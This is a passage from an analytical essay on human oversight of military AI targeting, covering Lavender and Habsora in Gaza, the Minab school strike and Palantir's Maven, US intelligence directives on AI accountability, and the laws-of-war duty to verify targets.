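Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the military's and the officers' accounts partly compatible, since both have a human acting between the software and the strike. The military's statement mostly concerns what its procedures require, while the officers described what they did. An army can require an independent examination and an officer can still spend only 20 seconds on it. The statement gives no figures on how reviews are done in practice, such as their usual length or the share of suggestions that analysts reject.

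On other points the two accounts contradict each other, including on whether the software predicted who was a militant. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview about their research on Lavender, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) say that it gave everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of belonging to or being close to a militant group. A system that does this is effectively a classifier, which is hard to reconcile with "simply a database". They say it learned, as SKYNET did, from known militants and from a much larger population whose status nobody had established.

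The score needs a threshold, and in their account everyone above it became a target. Lowering the threshold would mark more people, who would resemble known militants less than those already marked. So the error rate of one in ten, even if accurate, applies only to the threshold in use when it was measured. Multiplying it by 37,000 gives 3,700 wrongly marked people, but this assumes the same rate for the whole list. GreatReporter's *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) adds that the error rate came from an internal assessment, which no outsider has audited.

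A 20-second check for the target's sex could remove very few of these errors. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 marked people were not militants, and ten of those 100 were women. The check would remove the ten women and leave 90 mistakes among 990 people, so the error rate would fall from 10% to about 9%. One officer told +972 that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". An officer who accepted nearly every marked person would have contributed almost nothing by Douer and Meyer's measure.

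The number of names explains why the checks were so short. Twenty officers could get through 37,000 names in a little over ten hours at 20 seconds each, but would need about 46 working weeks at an hour each. Habsora created a similar pressure. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that it produced 100 targets in one day during the 2021 operation in Gaza, where the army had previously produced 50 in a year. GreatReporter cautions that these figures count targets suggested, not targets attacked. But to use the suggestions, the army would have had to do hundreds of times as much reviewing or make each review much shorter.

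The war may have made the labels worse. According to GreatReporter, Human Rights Watch found Israeli military publications that described methods linking people to armed groups through shared chat groups or frequent changes of phone and address. It cautioned that Lavender's exact inputs are not public. The NSA was also interested in frequent handset changes in Pakistan. In peacetime, frequent changes of phone or address might be a useful sign that someone is hiding. After months of bombardment, hundreds of thousands of displaced people will have moved house and borrowed relatives' phones. If Lavender used such signs, the war would have caused a severe distribution shift, raising the scores of people who had moved or changed phones only to survive.

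The six officers were unnamed, and Fortune (2024) could not verify their accounts. They may also have worked in units with unusually lax habits. But several described conduct that reflected badly on themselves, which gives some reason to believe them. In the copy held by the AI Incident Database, one source admitted to having personally authorised the bombing of hundreds of homes. *Naza*, a 2026 documentary co-directed by Abraham, adds testimony from soldiers, but this is not fully independent support because the same journalist gathered it.

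The military's side appears in a later NZ Herald article, apparently a reprint of a Washington Post investigation from December 2024. In it, an intelligence official said that an officer must sign off any recommendation, and the military said that its tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that the army had used the tools more for speed than for accuracy. Requiring an officer's sign-off does not ensure careful review, since the officer who spent 20 seconds on each name was also signing off.

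### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab and its grounds. The fullest public account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which draws on officials who were directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation and asked not to be named. The Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* and Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* give much the same account. Both credit Bloomberg, whose reporting also underlies the Los Angeles Times article, so all three articles share one set of sources.

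The number of dead is still uncertain. The Los Angeles Times and a United Nations fact-finding mission both put it above 150, and the newspaper's count includes at least 123 children. In March, Iranian officials claimed between 168 and 180 deaths, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, which quoted a journalist who doubted the figures and said no independent source had confirmed them. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) reported 168 students and 14 teachers. Some of the variation comes from counting different things, because 168 is the lowest claim for all the dead in the Fox News report but the number of students in the ARY News report.

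The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. ARY News, citing the New York Times, reports that the barrier between them and the school's separate entrance date from 2016. Commercial satellite images suggest that the walls were complete by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch, play markings and brightly painted walls. None of this was secret, and the school operated openly.

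According to Bloomberg, a US intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, which supplies information for targeting. That database still listed the site as military. Seven years later, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, drew up the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data.

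The analyst who wrote the note did the work that every later reviewer should have done, and got it right. The correction failed because it never reached the record that people used. The authority to correct an identification is of little use to analysts who can't make the correction in that record.

### What staff expected of Maven

The listing went into the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. Maven combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps staff plan and coordinate operations, including the choice of targets. Its recommended targets for the first day included the school. Staff had once taken hours to prepare such lists and check that the targets suited the operation's purpose. People involved in the Pentagon's review said that before the attack on Iran, much of that work took several minutes in Maven. US forces then struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

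Officials said some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven's artificial intelligence, expecting it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence about a target. It is unclear why they expected this.

Public accounts of Minab describe an outdated entry that people had made years before and nobody had corrected, which software then processed unchanged. They do not describe a classifier mislabelling an image of the school as a barracks, and no published finding has shown that a classifier contributed. Minab is therefore not evidence of how often classifiers misidentify buildings. The error is more like one from an old radar library, where the lookup works correctly but returns an identification that is no longer true.

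The staff reportedly erred by taking reassurance from the absence of an alert. Suppose that 1% of the entries in a targeting database are stale, and that staff believe the software flags nine in ten of them. They would expect about one stale entry among 1,000 unflagged targets. If the software does not check for stale entries, there would be about ten. Because the screen would look the same in both cases, trusting it would be an error of omission.

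Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence that its software had caused the mistake. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them.

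On this view, humans were to blame, and much of the evidence supports it. People made the entry, left it uncorrected and failed to connect two databases. The classification had been wrong for years before the Pentagon made Maven central to its operations, so slower methods had not caught the error either. Senior officials decided how many targets to strike and how soon.

But human error does not rule out fault in the system that included the software. Maven condensed hours of work into minutes, which may have removed the time in which somebody would have opened a recent photograph. This is uncertain, because staff with more time might have spent it on other questions. The reports do suggest that no one was checking for outdated entries at the last stage. Palantir thought the task belonged to the government, and some of the government's staff thought that Maven was doing it. This misunderstanding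 arose even though several former senior officers work for Palantir inside Central Command's headquarters, where they keep the software running.

### Reviewers who read the same entry

The formal process before a launch traditionally includes intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. If four reviewers each had an even chance of noticing an outdated database entry, independently of one another, only one such entry in 16 would get past them all. But a lawyer who is given a target labelled "Revolutionary Guard facility" will assess the legality of striking one. If all four reviewers start from the database entry and none looks at the site afresh, they will probably all miss the same mistake, and the number of signatures will make the target look safer to strike than it is.

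After a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021 because of a misidentification, the Biden administration built up teams whose work included mapping the civilians around a proposed target. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later dismantled most of them. People with direct knowledge said the cuts reduced several teams by about 90%, and Central Command's from ten people to one. These teams might have taken a fresh look at the Minab site, but none of their members reviewed it. The officials attributed this partly to the cuts and partly to a decision not to involve the teams in planning. Such reviews had become routine but were never mandatory, so planners could omit them without breaking a rule. It is unclear whether a review would have caught the mistake.

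Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies and for facts that would rule the target out. A person familiar with the matter said it had already caught some anomalies. The change is sensible, since software is well suited to comparing thousands of entries with recent images, but the function can only check data it has access to. If the analyst's note were still in an unconnected system, the new function would miss it, as the old one did. The few anomalies caught also don't show how many it missed. Central Command's staff now have a better reason to expect a warning, so it is more important that somebody measures how often the function fails to give one.

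### An unpublished investigation

The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike. President Trump first suggested that Iran was to blame, although weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have. By early March, a preliminary internal review had found that the United States was probably responsible. Hegseth then announced a formal investigation under a general from outside Central Command and promised to share the truth "when we have it". Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that he was committed to transparency.

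There has been little visible progress since then. In July, the Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had delayed its review of the intelligence. That month Trump told an interviewer he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what had happened. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the main report had been nearly complete for several months. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), the Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November.

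In September, the UN mission published a report that found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and that the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The report is not binding. The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, which had received the report, as having achieved nothing for human rights.

Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, the public account depends on what a few officials chose to describe, and they said they were limited in what they could share. Their account of many small failures is plausible, but with the blame divided among so many failures, no named person has had to answer for any of them. A full report could show who last confirmed the entry and when, who could have connected the two databases, and who told staff what Maven would check.

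### Errors that nobody outside can count

Even a company whose product is part of a system may not know what that product contributed. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's language model Claude at the time of the Minab strike. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

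Zaidan's fellow plaintiff was Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist who said he had narrowly escaped five air strikes in Syria in one summer and believed his own government was trying to kill him. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. District Court Holds U.S. Citizen Can Challenge His Inclusion* (2018) explains that the judge let his constitutional claims continue. A year later, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Zaidan et al v. Trump et al* (2019), she dismissed them under the state secrets privilege because neither side could argue the case without classified facts. A person whom a government has wrongly identified may therefore be unable to learn of the identification or correct it.

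TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını*, a hostile account by Turkey's state broadcaster of a +972 investigation, reports that the Israeli army recorded as a terrorist everyone who was killed after being flagged. The claim needs better support. If it is true, the army could not learn its error rate from its own records, because anyone wrongly flagged and killed would be counted as a correct identification. Retraining a classifier on those records would use its past mistakes as correct examples.

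Secrecy also prevents outsiders from confirming the benefits of these systems. The Israeli military may be right that its tools have reduced harm to civilians, and Maven may have removed more bad targets from American lists than it let through. Checking this would require knowing how often comparable targets were wrong with and without the software, and neither government has published that. The school in Minab was one of more than 1,000 targets, but this doesn't imply an error rate of one in a thousand, because the error became known through the deaths of more than a hundred children. If another outdated entry sent a missile into an empty warehouse the same day, nobody may have had a reason to report it.

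## Rules for intelligence analysts who use AI

Governments keep secret most evidence of how carefully their staff check a machine's identifications, but the United States has published many of the rules its intelligence analysts must follow. If the coastal post belonged to a US intelligence agency, a superior could use those rules to judge how the analyst handled "fire-control radar, score 0.96". The rules are strict about what an analyst writes but much looser about what the agency must give the analyst beforehand, such as enough time and the classifier's test results.

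### The power to reject a finding

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets common policy for the US intelligence agencies. Its AI policy is Intelligence Community Directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence*, which Avril Haines signed on 17 January 2025, three days before President Biden left office. ODNI has since amended the directive to reflect the Trump administration's orders ending federal diversity programmes, but kept the rules on accountability.

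Under section D.6, analysts and other staff remain "responsible and accountable for the analysis, decisions, and outcomes" that result from using AI. They must understand the appropriate use of each AI system they work with and be able to review, challenge and reject or replace its findings "when appropriate". Recipients of intelligence data must be told, for example by a watermark, when AI produced or substantially influenced it. An agency may omit this notice for operational or security reasons, or to protect its sources and methods.

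Under the directive, an analyst who wrongly reports a fire-control radar cannot pass the blame to the classifier. In return, the analyst has the authority to overrule it. The rule is harsh in holding analysts responsible for outcomes, since one who weighed the evidence well can still be wrong. The directive does not specify whether a superior should treat that analyst differently from one who copied the label without looking.

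It is also unclear who must ensure that analysts can reject a finding. ODNI lists 21 duties for agency heads, including audits, testing and staff training, but the list omits both this duty and telling recipients about AI. An analyst whose screen showed only the label could complain that the post did not comply with D.6, but could not name an official who had neglected a specific duty.

The notice to recipients matters because a commander who doesn't know that a machine produced the label has no reason to ask how well the machine was tested. The exceptions could be broad in signals intelligence, where states often hide even which frequencies they can detect. A watermark also doesn't reveal missing data. If a program had discarded some detections as low priority, it would have influenced the analyst's understanding of the strait, but there would have been no output to watermark.

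The directive applies to intelligence agencies, so it would probably not protect a warship's crew who received the same classifier label as an immediate warning. Only some of its risk-management rules apply to free public AI tools that an agency has not modified.

### Audits, errors and waivers

Directive 505 also requires each agency to have a chief AI officer, who oversees every AI system until it is retired. The agency must tell users how to report poor performance, respond to their reports, and have a process for establishing who is accountable for inaccurate outputs. It must audit its systems periodically and keep testing them for unexpected changes in performance. Every model must have an entry in a registry that staff across the intelligence agencies can search, subject to secrecy rules.

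If the coastal analyst noticed that the classifier kept giving the fire-control label to coastguard cutters, the analyst could report the mistake under these rules, and the agency would have to respond. Analysts at other posts might not hear of it, because officials decide what the registry entries contain and the directive does not require them to list known mistakes. At Minab, an analyst's correction had no effect because it was in a system that was not connected to the targeting database. A registry that omits known mistakes could similarly keep corrections from the people who need them.

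Each agency audits its own systems, and its own staff can review the results. Overseers outside the agencies have also begun to study rules for AI use. New Zealand's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security surveyed them from an intelligence perspective in Horsley's *Artificial intelligence frameworks and regulation* (2024).

An agency may also waive minimum risk-management practices if it reports each waiver within three days to the chief AI officer for all the intelligence agencies, who makes it available to ODNI's civil liberties officer. The directive doesn't expressly allow either officer to cancel a waiver, and it doesn't require the agency to tell the analyst about one.

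A waiver would not end the analyst's accountability, because D.6 is not one of the practices an agency may waive. If the agency waived a test of the coastal classifier, the analyst would still be accountable for relying on it, and might not know that nobody had done the test.

### How to write about a label

*Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) traces the common standards for writing intelligence to a 2004 law that Congress passed after the faulty 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. The current standards are set out in Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). The directive is older than most of the classifiers in use today, but Directive 505 requires agencies to design AI, where relevant, so that analysts can comply with Directive 203.

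Four of the nine "tradecraft standards" in Directive 203 are closely relevant to a classifier's label. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, including accuracy, age, possible deception and technical aspects of collection. For the coastal classifier, that means describing its test record, the age of its training recordings, the chance of a decoy and any change of receiver.

Analysts must also distinguish information from assumptions and judgements. A classifier's label is hard to categorise because it looks like a measurement but is an inference. It is clearest to report the fact that the classifier produced the label as information, and the presence of a fire-control radar as a judgement. The base rate of 1 in 200 is an assumption. The conclusion depends heavily on it, so the analyst should state it and explain what would follow if it were wrong.

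Under the standard on alternatives, analysts should give other plausible explanations and the signs that would make each more or less likely. ODNI considers this particularly important when an unlikely event could have serious effects, as is usual for analysts watching for an attack.

Under the fourth standard, which covers uncertainty, analysts who express a probability in words must use one of two sets of terms. ODNI discourages mixing the two sets. The last column of the table shows the results worked out earlier for the coastal signal.

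| Term | Equivalent term | Probability | Coastal example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% | |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% | The label alone (19%) |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% | The label and a partly dependent second classifier (31%) |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% | |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% | |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% | The label and the camera image (83%); the label wrongly counted twice (92%) |
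| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% | The score misread as a probability (96%) |

An analyst who mistook the score for a probability would report a fire-control radar as "almost certain", when the correct term based on the label alone is "very unlikely". The terms help catch a mistake that large, but they hide smaller differences that can matter. "Very likely" covers both the true 83% and the mistaken 92%, although only 92% passes the commander's 91% threshold for jamming the emitter. The commander therefore needs the figure as well as the term, and the directive does not forbid adding it.

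Small changes in an estimate can also move a result into another band. If the analyst estimated that 1 in 180 intercepts came from a fire-control radar instead of 1 in 200, the label alone would imply a 21% probability, and "very unlikely" would become "unlikely". The commander might think something had happened in the strait, when the analyst had only revised an estimate.

British government analysts use a similar published scale, the "probability yardstick" of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment. The scale has gaps between its bands, so 83% is "highly likely" but 92% falls between "highly likely" and "almost certain".

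Engineers often call a classifier's score its confidence, as in "the system is 96% confident". Directive 203 instead uses "confidence" to mean how good the basis for a judgement is, including the amount and quality of the evidence. An analyst can therefore judge a fire-control radar very likely and still have low confidence in that judgement because the evidence is thin. To prevent confusion, the directive forbids stating a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, as in "high confidence that an attack is unlikely".

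### Citing a classifier and testing it

A separate ODNI directive, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (Directive 206), requires a numbered endnote each time an analyst directly cites a source. A more detailed standard, 206-01, covers public and commercial information. The December 2024 version, which replaced an unpublished one from 2017, also explains how to cite classification models and generative AI, according to Federal News Network.

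Pangea Research explains the standard by comparing a model to a human source. A reader needs to know what a human source had access to and how reliable that person has been. For a model, the training data and the accuracy rate give the equivalent information. A checklist in Zubic's *ICS 206–01* asks for the tool's name, version and relevant settings, the origin of its training data, and performance figures such as precision and recall. For the coastal label, these are

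precision = correct fire-control labels / all fire-control labels

recall = correct fire-control labels / all fire-control radars

An analyst could copy the precision and recall correctly from the classifier's test report and still mislead the commander. If half the test signals came from fire-control radars, the reported precision would be 98%, but the precision in the strait would be 19%. Recall would be 95% in both. A better citation would include the rate at which the classifier mislabels other signals as fire-control radars, 2%, and the mix of signals in the test. The reader could then work out how often the label is correct in the strait.

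The standard may not apply to the coastal label, because an intercepted military radar signal is neither published nor for sale. If it doesn't, analysts would have to cite the model in detail for a label on a purchased satellite photograph, but a label on a secret intercept would need only the general description of sources required by Directives 203 and 206. Nothing about the two classifiers justifies this difference, which probably arose because ODNI was writing rules for open-source work. The sensible course is to cite both labels in the same detail.

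Performance figures are available only if somebody has tested the model. Under section 3334m of title 50 of the US Code, which PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies* reproduces, ODNI must have policies on monitoring models, auditing them and deciding when to retrain or retire them. Congress strengthened the law in December 2025, and the chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies, or another official whom the director chooses, must now set testing standards in proportion to risk. The standards must cover common uses "including machine translation, object detection, and object recognition". The law does not mention radar identification, but the standards could cover it because the list is not exhaustive. Each agency head must also track and evaluate the performance of AI the agency buys or builds.

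The duty to track performance is the most useful part of the law for the coastal post, and the hardest to carry out, because supervisors may never learn the true source of many intercepts. They could meet the duty partly by planting recordings of known emitters in the queue. The law lets agencies choose the method, and does not require them to test a classifier on the receiver it will use or to give the results to the analyst.

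### Two reports of one signal

Suppose the analyst sends the commander this message: "Hostile radar identified, 96% confidence." The word "hostile" turns a label for a type of radar into a claim about intent. "Identified" suggests that somebody has established which radar it is. The 96% comes from a comparison among three categories, and the commander couldn't tell from the message that a classifier was the only source.

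An assessment that followed the directives might read like this. The details of the test are invented, like the rest of the example.

> A fire-control radar is very likely (about 83%) to be active on bearing 047 from this post. We do not know which vessel carries it, who operates it or what they intend. This is the post's first report of the signal. At 02:14 a machine-learning classifier (version 3.1) labelled a pulse train on this bearing "fire-control radar". In its acceptance test it gave that label to 95% of fire-control radars and 2% of other signals, but the test used a different receiver and included only the three kinds of radar that the classifier can identify. A coastal camera shows a vessel on the same bearing with what looks like a tracking antenna. The camera operator had not seen the label. The estimate assumes that 1 in 200 intercepts in the strait comes from a fire-control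 radar, and that the classifier and the camera rarely mistake the same vessels. If the camera would also mistake three in ten of the vessels that the classifier mislabels, a fire-control radar is unlikely (about 32%). The signal could instead come from a coastguard cutter, a kind of radar that the classifier cannot identify, or a decoy. A second bearing or a closer image would help distinguish these possibilities. Confidence is low because nobody has tested the classifier with this receiver or measured how often it and the camera make the same mistake.

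This version gives the commander a reason to send the patrol vessel, which could get a closer image, and a reason not to jam the emitter yet. If the signal turns out to come from a cutter, a superior can see which assumption failed and whether the analyst had warned about it.

If a missile may be on its way, the warning should not wait for a six-paragraph report. ODNI allows analysts to adapt the standards to a product's purpose and timeline, so the analyst could telephone first: "Very likely a fire-control radar on 047, from a machine label and a camera image. It could be a coastguard cutter. Operator and intent unknown." This takes about ten seconds to say and still includes the likelihood, the machine's role and the main alternative.

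Directive 203 also rules out reporting every emitter as "unknown" to escape blame, because it says analysts should not avoid difficult judgements to reduce their risk of being wrong. A post that never reported a fire-control radar would be useless to the commander.

### What the analyst must have to comply

The longer assessment contains facts that a real analyst might not have. The rules could supply many of them, but usually with a qualification or through somebody else.

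| What the analyst needs | Rule that could help | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The pulse measurements behind the label | Directive 505 requires agencies to keep inputs and outputs traceable | Only "to the maximum extent practicable" |
| The classifier's version and test conditions | Directive 505 requires a registry entry for each model | Officials decide what the entry contains |
| Its error rates in the strait | Federal law requires agencies to track performance | Whether the results reach the analyst |
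| How common fire-control radars are there | Directive 203 tells analysts to use all relevant available information | Who, if anyone, has to measure it |
| Other users' reports of mistakes | Directive 505 requires the agency to receive and respond to them | Whether other users hear about them |

An analyst without these facts can still comply with Directive 203 by stating that they are missing. A commander ought to take a statement like "The classifier's error rate is unknown" seriously, but it doesn't help the analyst decide whether the label is right. Under Directive 505, the analyst would still be accountable for the outcome, even if the agency already had the missing test results.

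The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* (2020), a set of questions for people who buy, build or use AI, deals with this problem more directly than the directives do. They should ask who the accountable human is, whether that person knows it, what that person needs to know to judge the system's reliability, and how accountability passes from one person to another, which matters at every change of watch. They should also ask whether putting an accountable human into the process might introduce new biases, such as a tendency to look for confirmation of the classifier's label.

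These are good questions, but the framework describes itself as "not a checklist", and an agency could answer them badly without breaking a rule. Directive 505 gives the framework some force by requiring agencies to follow guidance of this kind when they design safeguards for privacy and civil liberties. But a wrong label on a foreign warship might endanger many people without raising a privacy or civil liberties concern.

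None of these texts sets a minimum time for reviewing a label. Officers told +972 that Israeli staff spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked. American rules do not apply to them, but D.6 might not forbid an American agency from working at the same speed, since an officer with 20 seconds and a reject button can formally reject a finding. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* reports that some AI-generated products already reach senior American policymakers with minimal human involvement.

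In the experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, a warning about errors increased checking, but a reminder of responsibility had no significant effect. This is a further, though weak, reason to doubt that D.6 would be enough by itself. It suggests that an agency should give its analysts the classifier's record of mistakes as well as the directive.

### One rule for many tasks

A defender of the directives could reply that the same few pages must cover tasks as different as translating telephone calls, sorting satellite images and identifying radars, and that no single review time would suit them all. If every fire-control label at the coastal post required ten minutes, the 493 labels in the earlier example would take 82 hours to review, and a missile could arrive before the first review ended. Ten minutes might also be far too short for deciding whether a named person belongs to an armed group.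 People can also satisfy a timer by leaving the label open while they do something else.

More rules would also have drawbacks. *Sustaining Decision Advantage*, a May 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that the existing standards are in danger of becoming a bureaucratic performance. It notes that relevance to the decision-maker is only the fifth of the nine standards and appears on the sixth page of an eight-page directive. An analyst who had to list alternatives for every routine contact would probably paste in the same paragraph each night.

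This is a convincing argument against a universal minimum, but it does not justify having no minimum at all. Directive 203 already allows agencies to write additional standards for their own missions. ODNI could require each agency to decide, for each classifier, what an analyst must review before sending an assessment, and to mark any report sent before that review as an unreviewed machine label. A missile warning could still go out at once, and the commander would know that nobody had checked it. Agencies may already have such rules and keep them secret, in which case outsiders can't judge them.

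### Which rules still apply

Directive 505 relies on National Security Memorandum 25 on AI, which is no longer in force. President Biden issued the memorandum in October 2024, together with a framework for managing AI's risks. The directive requires agencies to carry out impact assessments consistent with both documents, and it requires the risk rules for intelligence AI to include the framework's restrictions and minimum practices. On 5 June 2026 President Trump rescinded the memorandum "and associated guidance" in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

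| Text | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Section 3334m of title 50 | In force, with the December 2025 amendments |
| Directives 203 and 206, and sourcing standard 206-01 | On ODNI's list of directives and standards in July 2026 |
| Directive 505 | On the same list, but partly dependent on the rescinded memorandum |
| National Security Memorandum 25 | No longer in force since 5 June 2026 |
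| The 2024 risk framework | Probably no longer in force, but still on the intelligence agencies' website in November |
| The 2020 ethics framework | Still on the website in November, under a new name |
| The replacement policy on AI governance | Due by 3 September 2026, with no public text |

The ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* list carries a notice that the policies are under review for compliance with the president's directions. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *SI Ethics* page gives the ethics framework a new title, which differs only in replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", the administration's current term for AI. The page also lists the 2024 risk framework under a new title. Its listing might mean that officials still consider it valid, or only that somebody changed the titles without checking each document's legal status.

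The better reading is that Directive 505 is still in force, although someone could argue that it is "associated guidance" and lapsed with the memorandum. The White House orders agencies to update their existing policies once new guidance is out, which would make little sense if those policies had already lapsed, and ODNI still listed the directive several weeks later. On this reading, D.6 and the duties on audits and the registry remain in force, because none of them depends on the old memorandum. The status of the minimum risk practices is more doubtful. They may survive if ODNI had already copied them into its own rules. If it hadn't, it is unclear what an agency would be waiving when it issued a waiver.

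Trump's memorandum also treats accountability differently. It requires commanders and agency heads to ensure that the use of AI respects the law, privacy and civil liberties "at every level of command". AI systems must be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action. But it does not mention an analyst's power to reject a finding. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes Biden's version as a burden on the adoption of AI and presents accountability as a central part of the new policy. But the privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of supporting constitutional rights in words only.

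Officials are rewriting the documents that now define the analyst's position. In March 2026 ODNI was already drafting a framework and standards to speed up the use of AI, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026). Federal law requires ODNI to keep policies on monitoring and audits that are consistent with its AI ethics principles or any guidance that succeeds them, but it does not itself give analysts the power to challenge and reject a finding. A new directive could therefore remove that power, even while still holding analysts accountable, unless the ethics guidance then in force prevented it.

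## Who answers for a wrong identification

Directive 505 makes American analysts answerable to their own agencies, which can reprimand or retrain people but cannot decide whether anyone broke the laws of war. If a commander fires because of a wrong label and civilians die, lawyers have to settle what the commander did to check the target, whether anybody committed a crime, and whether the state owes compensation. They may conclude that the state broke the law even though no one acting for it committed a crime.

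### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regards the duty as customary law, which binds every state. Since 2023 the Pentagon has also instructed commanders, in its law-of-war manual, to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the available information indicates otherwise.

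The duty would not arise on an ordinary night at the coastal post, because there is no armed conflict and sending a patrol vessel to look is not an attack. Suppose instead that the two states are at war and the commander can fire a missile at the emitter. The duty then falls on the commander, although most of what the commander knows about the target comes from the analyst. (The protocol's wording for attacks at sea is slightly different, but naval law contains a similar duty to gather information first.)

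Britain and several other states declared when they joined the protocol that "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances of the moment, including military ones. Looking at the vessel is therefore feasible for a commander with a working camera and ten minutes, but not for one with a missile a minute away. Under the protocol, attackers who are in doubt must treat a person as a civilian and presume that a school or a house is not in military use. A high score does not remove the doubt if nobody knows how often such scores are wrong.

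Courts judge attackers by what they could have known at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating the Norwegian province of Finnmark. He had wrongly expected Soviet troops to pursue him there, but the judges accepted that he had honestly believed the destruction was necessary. Later courts have also required the belief to be reasonable. The Yugoslavia tribunal tried Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, and held in 2003 that prosecutors had to show that a reasonable person could not have believed the victim was a combatant.

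Whether a commander can reasonably rely on "fire-control radar, score 0.96" depends partly on what commanders in general know about classifiers. An officer who saw such a label in the system's first week might be excused for reading the score as a probability. It would be harder to excuse an officer whose training had covered base rates, or who had already seen the post raise dozens of false alarms.

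The duty also begins well before the night of the attack. In 2000 a committee reviewing NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the tribunal's prosecutor described the obligation to do everything feasible as "high but not absolute", and said a commander must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information about targets. A commander who never had the classifier tested on the post's own receiver might not meet that requirement, even if no one could have done more in the last ten minutes.

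### Honest mistakes and the state's responsibility

The statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians. An officer who sincerely mistook a trawler for a warship did not intend to attack civilians, and under the statute a mistake of fact is a defence if it removes the required intent. After an American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, killing 42 people, military investigators found that personnel had violated the law of armed conflict. They did not call the attack a war crime, because the crew had not known the building was a hospital. Sixteen people received administrative discipline, and nobody faced criminal charges.

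In Galić's case the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness, but not ordinary negligence, as a sufficient state of mind for criminal liability. An officer who knew that one in ten of a classifier's labels was wrong, and ordered attacks on all the labelled targets without checking them, might be reckless in this sense. The distinction also matters for Minab, where the UN mission described the American failure to verify the target as going "beyond negligence". National law may be stricter, since many states punish negligent killing or neglect of duty.

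Nor can prosecutors simply move up the chain of command. Under the court's statute, a military commander is criminally responsible for subordinates' crimes if

- the commander had effective control over the people who committed them,
- the commander knew, or should have known, that they were committing or about to commit crimes, and
- the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes or have them investigated.

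Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate. If the analyst and the missile crew made an honest mistake, there is no such crime for the commander to answer for. The classifier's error doesn't count as one either, because a program has no intentions and is not a subordinate. The commander might still be personally guilty of a crime, for example by ordering an attack recklessly.

A state can be responsible even if no individual is found guilty. Under articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches an international obligation. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and liable to pay compensation where the case demands it.

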